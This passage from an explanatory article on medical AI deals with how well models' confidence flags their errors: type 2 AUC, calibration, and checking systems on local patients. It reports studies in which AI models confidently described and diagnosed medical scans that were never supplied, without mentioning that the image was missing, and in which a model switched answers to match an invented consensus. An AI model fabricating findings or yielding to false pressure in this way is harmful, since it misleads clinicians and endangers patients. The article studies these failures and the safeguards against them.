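| PMC-VQA | 46% | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | 23% | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The model's confidence was an excellent guide to its errors on the test in the first row but almost useless on MedXpertQA, so a buyer who saw only the first row would expect too much of it. The expected calibration error was the same on both tests, so a hospital that monitored only calibration would have missed the difference.

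Unfamiliar questions are only part of the explanation, because MedXpertQA is also much harder, and even the untrained model had a lower type 2 AUC there. But the benefit of training also shrank, from 0.30 on the familiar collection to 0.11 and 0.03 on the others.

### Descriptions of scans that nobody supplied

The most extreme change in the data is a missing scan, which can happen when an upload fails. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models 200 questions about images without attaching any. One was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models described a non-existent image more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that it was missing or expressing any doubt. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reports that the study covered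 12 models and that the effect was particularly strong in medical diagnosis.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching any image. The model reported disease more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. The prompt stated that one image was attached, which made the model more likely to diagnose a missing image, though hospital software might send the same message after a failed upload. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, now have successors that may behave differently.

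Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check each reply for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and counted the remaining replies as mirages. They did not ask the models for numerical confidence. The study therefore shows that the models' wording gave no warning, but not whether their token probabilities would have.

It also casts doubt on type 2 AUCs from tests that use images. Four models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six such tests without the images. On MedXpertQA's image questions, GPT-5.1 was right 66% of the time with the images and 44% without them. On such tests, a model's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones just because some questions are easier to guess from the text.

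A model can report that an image is missing and still answer the question. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a medical model answered 60 exam questions with each image replaced by a blank. It mentioned the blank in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. Challenging its answers didn't reveal which ones lacked evidence. When the researchers invented a consensus for a different answer, the model changed its answer 94% of the time with the real image and 98% of the time with the blank one.

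### What confidence should do without a scan

When evidence disappears, confidence should fall as much as accuracy does. Senoglu and colleagues built this rule into their training by replacing some scans with black images. Let $c$ be the model's average confidence on a question and $a$ the share of ten attempts that it gets right. The training penalizes

$$\left[(c_{\text{scan}}-c_{\text{black}})-(a_{\text{scan}}-a_{\text{black}})\right]^2$$

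If removing the scan lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, the penalty is zero only when confidence also falls by 50 percentage points. Without this part of the training, the type 2 AUC on the familiar collection was about a fifth lower.

Even a model that followed this rule perfectly could be dangerous. Breast cancer is so rare among screened women that a model could answer "no cancer" with 99.4% confidence without receiving a mammogram and still be well calibrated. A deferral system might then accept the answer, even though neither the model nor a doctor had examined the woman's scan.

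Asadi and colleagues say that a model should refuse to answer when an image is missing and ask for it. It would be safer still to have ordinary software check, before the model runs, that a readable scan of the right patient and body part has arrived.

### Checking a system on local patients

The type 2 AUC can change even if a system treats every kind of scan as before. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on sharp scans and 60% on blurred ones, and is right at exactly those rates. Its type 2 AUC can differ between a hospital with equal numbers of each and one with newer scanners and few blurred images.

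| | Older scanners | Newer scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp scans | 100 | 190 |
| Blurred scans | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 88.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 AUC | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The system is more accurate at the second hospital and perfectly calibrated at both, but its confidence is less useful for finding errors there because nearly all the scans get the same score. A published type 2 AUC therefore describes how well a system's confidence separates correct answers from errors in a particular population. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, similarly advises researchers to reassess uncertainty on outside data and not to assume one threshold will work everywhere.

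A hospital can watch for changes in its scans or in the system's scores without knowing any diagnoses. But to find out whether the type 2 AUC has risen or fallen, it needs cases with confirmed diagnoses, including cases in which the system found nothing.

In the Hanoi data, checking 200 flags would have yielded about 87 right and 113 wrong, enough to estimate the type 2 AUC for flags to within about 0.08. But the network missed a finding in only about 3% of decisions where it raised no flag, so checking 200 of those would have yielded about six errors. To collect 100 missed findings, experts would have had to check about 300 X-rays for all twelve findings. For a rarer disease, the hospital would need many more X-rays.
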